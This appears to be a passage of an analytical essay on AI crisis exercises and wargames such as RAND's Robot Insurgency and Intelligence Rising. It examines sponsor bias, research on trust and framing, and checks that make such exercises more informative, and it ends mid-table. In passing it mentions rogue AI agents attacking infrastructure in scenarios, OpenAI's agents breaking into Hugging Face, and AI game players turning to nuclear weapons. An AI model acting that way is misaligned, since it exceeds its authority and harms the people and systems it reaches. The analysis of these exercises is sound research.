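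Other writers suspect different benefits. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, thinks the more immediate danger is that the people building AI will decide how society governs them. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, says that cigarette makers who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in 1953 decided to answer damaging science by asking for more research, whereas AI companies talk about a flood of possible future risks.

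The sales-pitch theory is the least convincing explanation of the companies' private exercises. Customers weren't supposed to see them, though someone told Axios, and in the scenario the companies' product wrecks the country and makes them hated. Lobbying is a better explanation because it fits both the audience and the timing. But a company that expected an attack would have good reason both to prepare for it and to prepare to lobby afterward. What the companies ask Congress for will be better evidence of their motives than the fact that they held the exercises. Asking for rules that only the largest firms could afford to follow would support Stoller's suspicion, while backing a kill switch that burdens the companies themselves would count against it.

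### Companies and safety charities

AI companies and the charities that warn about AI often make opposing demands, though critics sometimes treat them as one lobby. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, urged the White House to cut regulation so that American AI would stay ahead, as TIME reports. He appealed to fear of China, and warning of a runaway AI would have weakened his argument. Many of the organisations on Weiss-Blatt's map want strict regulation, and some want a moratorium, which would stop OpenAI from building its next product.

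Supporters and opponents of an AI pause would presumably prefer exercises with different outcomes. A charity campaigning for a pause could use one in which a pause prevents a catastrophe, while a company threatened with a pause would prefer one in which the players pause and China overtakes them.

It is harder to say what Anthropic stands to gain. Its founders promised to be more careful than their rivals, and it received early investment from Moskovitz and Tallinn, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Critics therefore accuse the safety movement of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. The company replies that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of powerful models, which would reduce Anthropic's sales but might hurt less cautious competitors more.

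Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. In the same year, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest (Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*). He no longer profits personally if Anthropic does well, but the charity still has more to give away if its shares rise.

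### Exercises run by governments

In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran its first simulated attack on a critical AI system. More than 50 experts from American and foreign governments and from industry spent four hours on it, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. The agency didn't disclose the scenario, but an official said it explored threats people were already seeing. One of the main results was that officials and companies learned whom to call. CISA also planned to use the lessons in a guide to handling AI security incidents.

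This exercise dealt with attacks on AI systems, so unlike Robot Insurgency, it didn't require anyone to believe that an AI could turn on its owners. Even so, the government held it at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, and Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir all sent people. Companies that help write the guide may be able to keep expensive duties out of it. But they also know how their systems work, so excluding them would have made the exercise much less useful.

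Jake Sullivan told TIME that the White House began planning in 2022 for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce met in the Situation Room with science advisers and intelligence staff. Sullivan became more concerned about AI during his time in office and came to regard the darker view of it as "a distinct possibility". He hasn't said how the exercises ended, so outsiders can't judge whether they contributed to that change or reflected it.

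| Exercise | Who pays | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's Robot Insurgency | RAND and its donors | The plot, the make-up of each group and the findings |
| Intelligence Rising | Donors and some clients | Slides, the facilitators' study and the charity's accounts |
| AI companies' private exercises | Presumably the companies | Press reports and OpenAI's short statement |
| CISA's 2024 simulation | The US government, with Microsoft as host | The purpose, the length and some participants |
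| White House planning from 2022 | The US government | Sullivan's outline |

The RAND and Intelligence Rising exercises are the easiest to examine, and their donors have drawn the most criticism, partly because disclosure gives critics something to quote. Public money doesn't guarantee a fair game either, as Millennium Challenge showed when its organizers refloated a sunken fleet. An agency can want a bigger budget or a flattering result just as much as a donor can want a law passed.

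### How a sponsor bends a game without giving orders

The best account of these pressures comes from military wargaming. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) draws on more than thirty years' experience, most recently at the US Naval War College. He writes that a game can't succeed without the game director's boss, the senior players and the sponsor, but that any of them can ruin it. He calls them the three witches, after those in *Macbeth*.

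He has seen all three do damage. In one major game, a senior leader from the director's own organisation and the sponsor's representative demanded changes halfway through. The director presented analysis against the changes, but they overruled him. Nobody could then compare what players did before and after the change. In another game, a retired three-star officer redesigned the rules during play and spoiled the results that a serving four-star officer had asked for. Neither case seems to have involved a plot. Senior people are used to taking charge, and they may not realise that they no longer know much about designing games.

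Downes-Martin also describes sponsors who arrive with an answer they want to promote, and says that it is a conflict of interest for them to influence the design. He borrows a warning from research on scientific fraud, which identifies three conditions present in nearly every case:

- the researchers thought they already knew the answer;
- they were under career pressure;
- they worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly.

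The director of a sponsored exercise can bend the results without being told to. She knows what the sponsor hopes to hear and who decides on the next contract, and she makes dozens of small choices about the plot, the players and the wording of the report, each of which may be defensible. Almost no AI crisis exercise can be repeated exactly, because a new group of players will never have quite the same conversation. Many organisers also think they already know at least part of the answer. That doesn't make them frauds, but it means the usual protections against bias are weak.

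A sponsor can have an even larger effect through the choice of whom to support. Suppose that 100 honest designers each want to build an AI exercise, and that 30 of them think loss of control is the greatest danger. A donor who shares that view supports half of those 30 and one in ten of the other 70. The donor then pays for 15 exercises about loss of control and 7 about everything else, so

15 ÷ (15 + 7) ≈ 0.68

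or 68% of the exercises concern a danger that only 30% of the designers put first. Nobody has told a designer what to write, and all 22 could truthfully say that the donor had no influence over their findings. RAND's assurance about its donors may be entirely accurate and still leave this effect untouched.

Downes-Martin's remedies deal mainly with direct interference. He proposes that the sponsor's organisation give up control of the game's budget, an arrangement he calls mission funding, and that directors have no career stake in the result. Before designing the game, the director should interview the sponsor in person and ask what the sponsor wants, why, and why the problem remains unsolved. The last answer often reveals hidden agendas. If anyone later insists on changing the game, the report should say who did it and what effect it probably had. Designers at the research organisation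 CNA, writing in War on the Rocks, similarly begin by asking what outcome the sponsor's organisation wants from the wargaming.

RAND meets part of this standard, since no client ordered Robot Insurgency, but its donors can still decline to give again. Intelligence Rising has a different problem, because its designers have worked for themselves and, in a sense, sponsored themselves. The unpaid facilitators had no financial reason to favour a frightening result, but they had strong opinions, which an interview with a sponsor wouldn't have removed.

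### From motive to error

None of this shows that an exercise reached the wrong conclusion. Adelstein rightly told Roytburg that the fact that some wealthy people agree AI is a serious risk "isn't an argument against it". But a reader who has to rely on an organiser's word can reasonably give it less weight when the organiser has something to gain.

A finding should count for less when the organiser stands to gain from it, and how much less depends on how likely the organiser was to report it even if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the government is unprepared for a rogue AI. A team with no stake in the answer would report "unprepared" 90% of the time if that were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Its report is three times as likely if the government is unprepared, so the reader should move from 50% to 75%. A team that hopes to raise the alarm might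 report "unprepared" 90% of the time if it were true and 75% of the time if it were false. Its report is only 1.2 times as likely if the government is unprepared, so the reader should move only to about 55%.

If the team would say the same thing whatever it found, a reader who started at 50% should stay there. The report should not make the reader more confident that the government is prepared in any of these cases. Someone who rejects a warning because a worried billionaire paid for it is treating an uninformative report as evidence that the warning is false.

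The discount also applies only to claims that readers have to take on trust. Readers can check whether the United States has a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI without knowing anything about Tallinn's finances. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face regardless of who paid for the exercises, and the company would, if anything, have had a commercial interest in keeping quiet about it.

The interests of critics and opponents of regulation deserve the same scrutiny. Sacks comes from venture capital, has long favoured a lightly regulated AI industry and, after leaving the White House, launched his own political fund to campaign on AI. OpenAI gains if Congress accepts Lehane's argument about China. On a far smaller scale, Lawson asks readers to pay for a newsletter that teaches them to see through AI hype, and Weiss-Blatt's reputation depends partly on there being a panic to expose. But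 what she stands to gain doesn't determine whether her map of the donors is accurate, and the same applies to the organisers and their claims about AI.

Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Gruetzemacher and colleagues gained nothing by admitting that they had pushed narratives in particular directions, and few designers make such admissions. Warnings from AI companies are harder to judge, because the same sentence can impress an investor and alarm a regulator. A company's warning that its next model could be dangerous is better evidence if the company then delays selling the model than if it gives the warning at the launch.

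## How framing and sponsorship affect trust in an exercise

People who hear that a donor paid for an exercise form an impression of whether the organisers were fair, and rarely calculate how much to discount the findings. That impression may also depend on the exercise's title, setting and stated aims. Researchers have studied such impressions using drug trials, economics papers, chatbots and news articles, but apparently not AI crisis exercises, so applying the results here takes some guesswork.

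### Competence, honesty and procedure

An official might trust RAND's analysts to understand cyberattacks and to report faithfully what players said, but still object that one organisation chose the attacker, chaired the meeting and decided which remarks mattered. Better credentials wouldn't reassure her about that procedure, though letting an outsider choose the attacker might.

Surveys of scientists' reputations make similar distinctions. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists*, by Walter, Ophir and colleagues, reports how a panel of American adults rated AI scientists on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. The panel rated them somewhat lower overall than scientists in general.

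Experiments on food research suggest that people's trust in a study depends a good deal on whether they think the partnership behind it is fair. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) described a planned study of trans fats to 526 Americans and one of genetically modified grain to 627 others, varying only the list of research partners. Including the cereal maker Kellogg's lowered the partnership's perceived fairness on a seven-point scale by 0.92 points in the trans-fat experiment and 0.73 in the grain experiment. It also made people less willing to rely on the results, and doubts about fairness appeared to explain almost all of that reluctance in the statistical analysis.

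Adding respectable partners only partly made up for Kellogg's involvement. Kellogg's alone scored 3.64 for fairness on trans fats. Kellogg's together with a university, a government health agency and a campaigning group of scientists scored 4.56, while those three without Kellogg's scored 5.29. Only about 30 people rated each combination, so the exact gaps are uncertain. If exercises work the same way, an agency that holds one at Microsoft's offices will look less fair to some people even if it invites Microsoft's critics.

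### What a funder's name does

For *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) surveyed academic economists and 1,500 members of the American public. Respondents read short descriptions of research findings and rated how much they believed them. After learning of a possible conflict of interest, they reported that their trust fell by 28% on average.

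The amount of money made little difference, with a $10,000 consulting fee reducing trust by 37% and a $1 million fee by 44%. Control over the work mattered more. Trust fell by 52% when a company that supplied data kept the right to review the paper, but rose by 12% when the company gave up that right. On this evidence, readers of RAND's report might care less about the size of each gift than about whether any donor could see the draft and ask for changes.

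These percentages are approximate because respondents chose from phrases such as "somewhat" and "seriously", which the researchers converted into changes of 20% and 50%. The comparisons between conflicts of interest are therefore more reliable than the individual figures. Respondents also knew the survey was about such conflicts, and each question drew their attention to one, which may have affected their answers.

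Doctors don't always trust a study less when they learn that industry funded it. According to NEJM Clinician, 269 American internists each read three summaries of fictitious drug trials and had less confidence in those described as paid for by a drug company. But *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) found no such effect among 395 Dutch psychiatrists, who rated the credibility of a fictitious trial at an average of 4.64 out of 10 with industry funding and 4.76 without it. A French trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no large effect either.

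The Dutch psychiatrists strongly agreed that drug companies can influence results. But each of them read only one summary, without knowing what the researchers were testing, whereas the American doctors could compare three, which may explain why the two groups responded differently. Similarly, a funding note at the back of an exercise report may change few minds until a journalist puts it in a headline.

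Officials also respond to the name of the host. Doberstein, a political scientist in Canada, gave government policy staff the same reports under different authors' names. UBC Okanagan's *Do think tanks matter?* (2016) describes how the staff found a report by the Fraser Institute, a think tank, much more credible when he attributed it to an academic. They found a university economist's study less credible when he attributed it to another think tank. Only the names changed, so these officials were using them to judge the source's competence, honesty or both.

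### Telling people what the exercise is for

An organiser who wants officials to worry about AI could tell them that this is the aim. The best recent evidence on the effect of doing so comes from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), in which 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them without revealing that goal. Participants rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

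People who received no disclosure moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position, and those who saw a prominent label identifying it as AI moved about as much, at 13.1 points. But people who also read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose, moved only 6.3 points. They argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

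The AI label probably failed because almost everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. Reminding players that a crisis is fictional may fail for the same reason. Telling them something they don't know should have more effect. For instance, the designers of Intelligence Rising could have told early players why they made AI advance so quickly in the game.

Warned participants still moved about half as far as the others, so open advocacy lets an audience make some allowance for it, but perhaps not enough. Disclosure might also reduce an organiser's influence less than it reduced the chatbot's, because in the experiment it revealed an attempt at concealment as well as a purpose. But a story that absorbs people for several hours may weaken the warning.

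### Catastrophic and practical messages

Campaigners have tested which AI dangers move people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 groups of four messages, drawn from a set of 18, and asked which message in each group was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk came last of six themes. The method only ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't show that talk of extinction reduces support for regulation. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have an interest in the results, though they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to rank low.

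Warnings of catastrophe can still persuade people when they follow less extreme concerns. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that recorded their reactions as they listened to messages. One storyline appealed to both conservative and liberal men and women. It began with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face breach and ended with future catastrophes. The finding concerns support for safety guardrails, and the summary gives no effect size.

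The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that a majority of 1,007 likely voters supported measures for deploying AI safely rather than a ban or no regulation. Framing can shift such opinions. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told 2,142 Americans about either the good or the bad effects of AI on the environment. Hearing about the good effects lowered support for regulation and raised support for government subsidies to adopt AI-enabled technology.

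None of these studies measured fairness. An organiser who chose a modest data-breach scenario because it tested well would be steering opinion as much as one who chose killer robots to frighten people, and the audience would be less likely to notice.

### Titles, settings and invitations

The title Robot Insurgency suggests rebels with a common cause, but the agents in RAND's scenario don't communicate and their goals are unknown. It also names the culprit, which would spoil the puzzle in turn 1 for any player who saw the title beforehand.

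The closest available experiment is Hou, Hao and colleagues' *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which tested 815 Americans. Most read neutral articles about AI, either with human-like language, such as saying that models "think", or with that language removed. The two versions changed opinions by about the same amount. A separate group of 97 read articles about the grave dangers of AI, and afterwards they saw AI's effect on society as more negative and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence on whether they had become more worried about losing control was inconclusive.

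This suggests that a dramatic title would matter less than the plot. But the word "insurgency" not only makes software sound human but also leads people to expect a particular kind of event. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that killer robots and similar film clichés make a takeover seem like entertainment. The same title could alarm one official and persuade another that the exercise isn't serious. RAND could test the title's effect by sending some officials the same scenario under a plain title, such as "Unattributed Attack on Connected Machines".

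The choice between "wargame" and "preparedness exercise" is harder to judge. The word "wargame" suggests an enemy and a winner, which may lead players to treat China or the AI as an opponent before they know what has happened. "Preparedness exercise" sounds calmer, but it implies that the danger deserves preparation. A sceptic might object to "wargame" at once and not notice what "preparedness exercise" implies.

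A national-security setting probably has more influence than either term, because it determines who is in the room and what powers they can use. Players who sit as the president's security committee will naturally discuss counterattacks and emergency powers. The setting may also make the subject more respectable to some audiences. In the tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Other people may ask why security officials are in charge. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans who should decide how advanced AI develops, AI companies came fourth, behind international scientific bodies, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

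The wording of an invitation affects who attends. "See how close we are to losing control" will attract people who already think we are close, whereas "Help us find out whether current plans would work" gives a doubter a reason to come. In March 2026, Harvard hosted an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title conveys only urgency. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 89 people who completed both surveys arrived with a median estimate of 50% for the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment, and left with a median of 70%.

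Among newcomers to the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. No self-described expert raised theirs, and 20% lowered them. The experts may have already heard the arguments, or they may have had less admirable reasons for not being persuaded. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the change any evening spent discussing AI would have produced. But the high initial estimates show why agreement among people who accept an urgent invitation is weak evidence that outsiders would agree.

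### Event 201

On 18 October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held a pandemic exercise called Event 201 in New York with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Leaders from business, government and public health had to respond to a fictional coronavirus that killed 65 million people. The centre's advance announcement, *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019), named the hosts and invited the public to watch online. Eric Toner, a senior scholar at the centre, told Contagion in *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics* that the centre's exercises were "primarily educational tools". He wanted to show leaders that a severe pandemic could disrupt a country as much as a national-security crisis.

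On 17 January 2020, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) and its partners published seven recommendations, warning that the next severe pandemic could cause cascading economic and social damage and would require governments and companies to work together to an unprecedented degree. Covid-19 began to bear out these warnings within weeks.

By 24 January 2020, stories were circulating online that the hosts of Event 201 had predicted 65 million deaths from the new virus. Some people also accused them of planning the pandemic. The centre replied that day in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that it had made no prediction, had called the scenario fictional at the time of the exercise, and had used model inputs that were not similar to the real virus. Fact-checkers repeated the denial, including Snopes in *Did Health Experts ‘Predict’ New Coronavirus Could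 Kill 65 Million People?* and Full Fact in *Event 201 didn’t predict the Covid-19 pandemic*.

Experts often rehearse for pandemics, and the timing looked suspicious only to people who didn't consider this. If somebody holds a large pandemic exercise every year, every real pandemic will begin within 12 months of one. A respiratory virus is also an obvious scenario for anyone who studies pandemics.

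Event 201's hosts disclosed its sponsors, let the public attend and gave a broadly correct warning, but some people still thought they were criminals. Their accusers treated the warning's accuracy as evidence of dishonesty, though it was good evidence of competence. These stories don't show how many people believed the accusation, or whether the officials the exercise was meant for stopped trusting it.

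AI companies should expect more suspicion than Johns Hopkins faced after Event 201, its pandemic exercise, if one of their scenarios comes true. Johns Hopkins didn't make the thing its exercise was about, but OpenAI builds the kind of agents that its own crisis planning has to consider. After a major cyberattack by an AI agent, people would reasonably ask what the company had known when it rehearsed for one. A dated record of the scenario, its purpose and what the company did afterwards would help the company answer, though the reaction to Event 201 suggests that it wouldn't satisfy everyone.

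### False alarms

Organisers also have to consider what happens if the disaster doesn't come. In Carnation, Washington, an emergency siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she thought waiting was probably wrong.

In a laboratory version of this problem, participants decided whether to salt roads on cold nights, and some received advice from a computer program. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) compares two versions of the advice. The standard version recommended salt 45 times, and 29 of those were false alarms (64%). A more cautious version recommended it 56 times, with 38 false alarms (68%), so only two of the 11 extra recommendations were correct. People trusted the cautious version less and followed it less often, though the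 effect was moderate.

Even the standard advice was wrong more often than right, because salting a dry road usually costs less than leaving an icy one untreated. An honest forecaster who warns of a disaster whenever its chance reaches 10% could be wrong nine times out of ten. A high rate of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster is exaggerating, but it can still make people stop listening.

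Studies of real tornado warnings disagree about how much harm false alarms do. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where false alarms had been more common. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey in the south-eastern United States, found no link between a county's actual rate of false alarms and whether residents took protective action. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their beliefs about false alarms didn't match the local record. *False alarms and near misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023) advises agencies to be open about their mistakes, which it says can limit scepticism.

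An exercise becomes a false alarm when its organisers or publicity say the disaster is coming, not merely when its story stays fictional. The executives who reportedly expect a major cyberattack within 6 to 12 months have made a forecast that people can check, like a tornado warning. But people must wait much longer to check it, and they get far fewer chances to learn how reliable such forecasts are. One conspicuous miss could damage trust more than a false tornado warning does, or people might forget the forecast before it expires. We can't tell from the weather studies which is more likely.

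### Trust in the wrong exercises

In the American study of internists, which Petrie-Flom Center (2012) also summarises, industry funding made even large, well-designed trials less credible to the doctors. They were probably too harsh on the best trials. Barrios and colleagues found that, across medical research, industry-funded studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report a significant result that benefited the sponsor. The gap was very large for observational studies, in which researchers only watch what happens, and much smaller for randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment.

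AI exercises have few of the safeguards that protect a randomised trial, so a sceptical reader has better reason to care who paid for them. But an AI company could add safeguards by running one scenario 40 times, tossing a coin each time to decide whether the attacker was an AI or a hostile state, and letting its critics analyse the notes. Readers who then dismissed the results because of the company's name would be making the same mistake as the doctors.

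An audience can also trust poor work because it doesn't see the sponsor. In a British experiment, *The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science*, people trusted a research foundation's involvement in science more before they understood that its money came from tobacco. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how technology companies can similarly make research look more legitimate by paying academics to do it instead of their own staff. An AI company could pay a university to run its scenario. Officials who judged the exercise by the university's name would trust it more, even if the company had written the plot, chosen the roles and decided what the players could ask for.

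## How to tell an exercise that teaches from one that steers

If officials can't judge an exercise by who hosted it, they have to ask what it could have shown. That is usually less than the report suggests, but organisers can make an exercise more informative with a few checks, some of which need almost no extra resources.

### What a played crisis can establish

Robert Rubel (2006), then chair of the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, calls the knowledge games produce "indicative" in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*. He means that a game can at best show what might happen and which causes might lead to which effects. An engineer with good measurements and tested formulas can be very confident that a bridge will stand, but someone who designs a game about a war or a runaway AI has to leave out important factors and may not know which ones.

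Some findings are much firmer than that. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that federal help would not come unless it formally asked. In a joint military game, the players discovered that none of the armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. Both facts were true outside the game, and people could check them afterwards. RAND's players reached the same kind of finding when they concluded that the United States had no plan for a rogue AI attack.

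Rubel similarly argues that when players use real communication procedures to command imaginary forces, researchers can study how they command much as they would an experiment, because only the battle is simulated. In the same way, if former officials spend half of an AI exercise arguing over who may order a data centre to disconnect, their confusion is real even though the rogue agent is invented.

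A game can't show how often something will happen. Players take more risks than they would in life, because nobody dies and they don't have to deal with what would happen after the last move. In Cold War games, players on the American side often left groups of landing ships exposed and lost them. Dice can also decide the outcome. In a board game at the college, a small fleet destroyed a larger one after a run of lucky rolls, and the losing player complained that it was "a dice game, not a capabilities game".

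Rubel would probably deny that RAND's exercise is a wargame, since its data consist of what the players said. Insiders call this kind of discussion a BOGSAT, a "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table". It can still reveal that a plan is missing, but an expert's opinion is no better supported because she gave it during a game. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave findings more weight the more often they came up across different games. But the same senior people tended to be invited each time, and they made much the same comments. RAND wants to look for trends across its scenarios, so it would help readers to know how many players took part more than once.

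### Four types of policy game

The game designer Elizabeth Bartels, whose work Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on, distinguishes four types of policy game:

- system exploration, which brings together what different people know about a problem;
- alternative conditions, which compares players' decisions when one circumstance changes;
- innovation, which looks for new responses;
- evaluation, which judges a proposed plan against some standard.

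Robot Insurgency is mostly system exploration, with some innovation. Players said that a back channel to Beijing would help, but nobody tried one in the game. To evaluate one, the designers would have needed believable rules for how China and the AI agents would react, and nobody knows enough to write those rules with confidence. A report misleads its readers if it presents ideas from an exploratory game as though the game had tested them.

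In *Then What?*, Rubel lists influence as one use of wargaming in the American armed forces, alongside research, education and training. In an earlier article, he explains that many government bodies sponsor games to get people to "buy into" a concept. A game can do this very well without providing any evidence that the concept is sound.

### Findings that repeat the rules

Suppose the designers of an exercise believe cooperation prevents AI disasters. They write a rule under which the chance of catastrophe is 60% if the teams race and 10% if they sign a treaty. They run 40 games, and the teams sign a treaty in half of them. On average, 12 of the 20 races end in catastrophe, compared with 2 of the 20 games with a treaty. The designers then report that cooperation reduced catastrophes by five-sixths.

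That may be true of the real world, but the games are not evidence for it, because the designers only got back the numbers they had put in. They could report that half the groups failed to sign, and what stopped them, because those results came from the players.

Circular findings are harder to spot when a facilitator decides the outcomes. Rubel explains that umpires sometimes start from the situation they need for the next move and work out what must have happened to produce it. This is common and harmless in teaching games, but he says nobody can use such a game to find out "who would win".

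Rubel's example is Global 2000, a naval game about fighting with networked computers. A small group of experts played the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, they approved aggressive action very quickly, and the commanders struck first and won decisively. The official report praised the speed of command that networks allow. Rubel, who was there, thought the approvals were too unrealistic for the game to support this conclusion. An AI exercise would have the same flaw if its facilitator let Washington and Beijing reach an agreement in ten minutes and then reported that diplomacy can keep up with a runaway AI.

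The starting scenario can have this effect without any rulings. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a game that China always wins because it opens with China fully mobilised and American forces out of position. The paper adds that the way organisers prepare games often pushes them towards the worst case.

A reader can test whether a finding is circular by asking what the players could have done to produce the opposite result. Intelligence Rising's finding that no team delayed its transformative AI passes this test, but its finding that companies outpace governments mostly fails.

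### Checks before play

Organisers can start by publishing the premises, the rules and the facilitator's instructions. This lets readers spot circular findings, because someone who sees the treaty's 10% in the rules won't treat it as a finding when it reappears in the results. If the game depends on surprise, the organisers can wait until after the last run. Once the material is public, they need a new scenario for the next series, and a charity that sells games has given away part of its product.

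When a facilitator improvises, someone has to write down each ruling and the assumption behind it. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a paper that borrows methods from wargaming to study AI systems that grade other AI systems, recommends this. It describes adjudicators as "dominant players" who have more influence over the result than any other participant.

Organisers should also state the exercise's purpose, who sponsored it, and whether the sponsor could change the scenario or the report. This may be embarrassing, but it takes only a paragraph and shows readers which claims to check for themselves. Rubel goes further and wants someone with no stake in the results to sponsor the game, or at least analyse it. Because contractors hope for the next contract, he suggests using academic gaming centres whose staff can't be fired for unwelcome results. Small charities would find that hard to arrange.

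Facilitators who had no part in the design would catch hints and assumptions that the designers no longer notice. These facilitators need training and probably a fee, and an outsider who doesn't share the designers' opinions about AI may also know less about it. A cheaper substitute is to give the players' written moves to a second adjudicator who hasn't heard the first one's rulings. If one of them thinks a ban on chip exports leads to war and the other doesn't, the exercise's report shouldn't present the war as a consequence of the ban. *Thumb on the scale* also suggests having people try to break the adjudication, as security testers do with software.

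### Checks in the room

Organisers can invite people who doubt the premise. A group that already expects AI to escape human control won't ask why nobody noticed the agents spreading, but a sceptical network engineer might. But doubters can also ruin a session. Rubel says players often "fight the scenario", objecting to the story partly to protect themselves in case they lose. He also warns that cynical players stop trying, which contaminates the results. A reasonable compromise is to ask doubters to play in good faith and write down their objections as they go.

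Those objections are useful only if the facilitator asks for them in the debrief. She could have everyone write down the least believable step in the story before anyone speaks, since a junior analyst may not want to contradict a former deputy secretary. She could then ask which recommendations the group would still make without that step. This takes perhaps 20 minutes, a lot in a two-hour session, but it identifies recommendations that depend on something the players didn't believe.

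The organisers must also be willing to take unwelcome findings seriously. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese fleet's staff played through their plan, and the umpires revived an aircraft carrier that American bombers had sunk. Historians often cite this as a sign of arrogance. Rubel defends the umpires, because the dice had given the bombers a very unlikely hit. He thinks the planners' real mistake was their response when somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet while it was raiding the island. They didn't even order more searches in the direction an ambush would come from, and the Americans were waiting there.

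Questionnaires before and after play can show whether the players learned anything or only became more worried. They should test knowledge as well as concern, for example by asking who has the legal authority to disconnect a water system. If the players' estimate of the danger has doubled but they still can't answer, the exercise has frightened them without teaching them who has that authority. Comparing the players with a group that spent the same two hours in a briefing would show whether the play itself made a difference.

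The forms take about ten minutes each time, and officials may refuse to put their opinions in writing. Somebody other than the designers should write part of the test, or it will only measure whether players absorbed the designers' lessons. The test should also check that players understood the scenario. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) did this with AI models, asking them 41 questions about the rules, the scoring and the current state of play before drawing conclusions from a game about an AI race.

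### Changing one premise

The most informative check, and the most expensive, is to run the same exercise many times and change a single premise in half of the runs. Suppose 20 similar groups play a crisis in which an advanced AI system has started behaving strangely. Ten groups, chosen at random, learn in turn 2 that the AI is misaligned, while the other ten learn that it has an ordinary software fault. Everything else stays the same, including the facilitator and the list of options.

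If 9 of 10 groups recommend a pause in AI development when the AI is misaligned, but only 3 of 10 do when it isn't, the advice depends on the premise. The exercise's report should then say "pause if the AI is misaligned" and not call for a pause in general. If the figures are 9 and 8, the premise doesn't seem to matter much.

Neither result settles whether a pause is a good idea. A result of 9 and 3 is what one would hope for from sensible players, because their advice changed with the facts. A result of 9 and 8 could mean that the groups found a reason to pause that applies in both cases, such as not knowing what was wrong until a week later. It could also mean that the players arrived wanting a pause, or that the facilitator kept hinting at one. Telling these explanations apart would require checking the notes and the debrief.

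Ten runs of each version are also too few to measure the premise's effect precisely. If the premise made no difference, a gap as large as 9 against 3, in either direction, would turn up about 2% of the time. The effect is therefore probably real, but it could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 81 percentage points.

The 9 and 8 are weaker still. Imagine that the premise matters a good deal, and that only 60% of all such groups would recommend a pause when the AI has an ordinary fault. The chance that at least 8 out of 10 groups do so anyway is

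45 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4² + 10 × 0.6⁹ × 0.4 + 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.17

or about one in six. Similar figures from ten runs are therefore poor evidence that the premise has no effect.

RAND's four runs would be far too few to show whether the premise affects what groups recommend. If two groups played each of two versions and exactly two of the four recommended a pause, there would be a one in three chance that both had played the same version, even if the premise made no difference. Organisers can't solve this by counting players instead of groups, because ten people who have argued with one another for two hours don't provide ten independent opinions.

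League and Dawson reported a real example in War on the Rocks in September 2026, though the players were AIs. After League and Dawson changed the game itself, players that had been looking for ways out of a conflict turned to nuclear weapons. League and Dawson acknowledge that they can't tell why from a few runs.

### The two best-documented exercises

| Check | RAND's Robot Insurgency | Intelligence Rising |
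|---|---|---|
| Rules and premises | Plot and session format published | Slides published; the developers have kept many rules to themselves |
| Purpose and sponsor | Both stated; donors named without amounts | Both stated |
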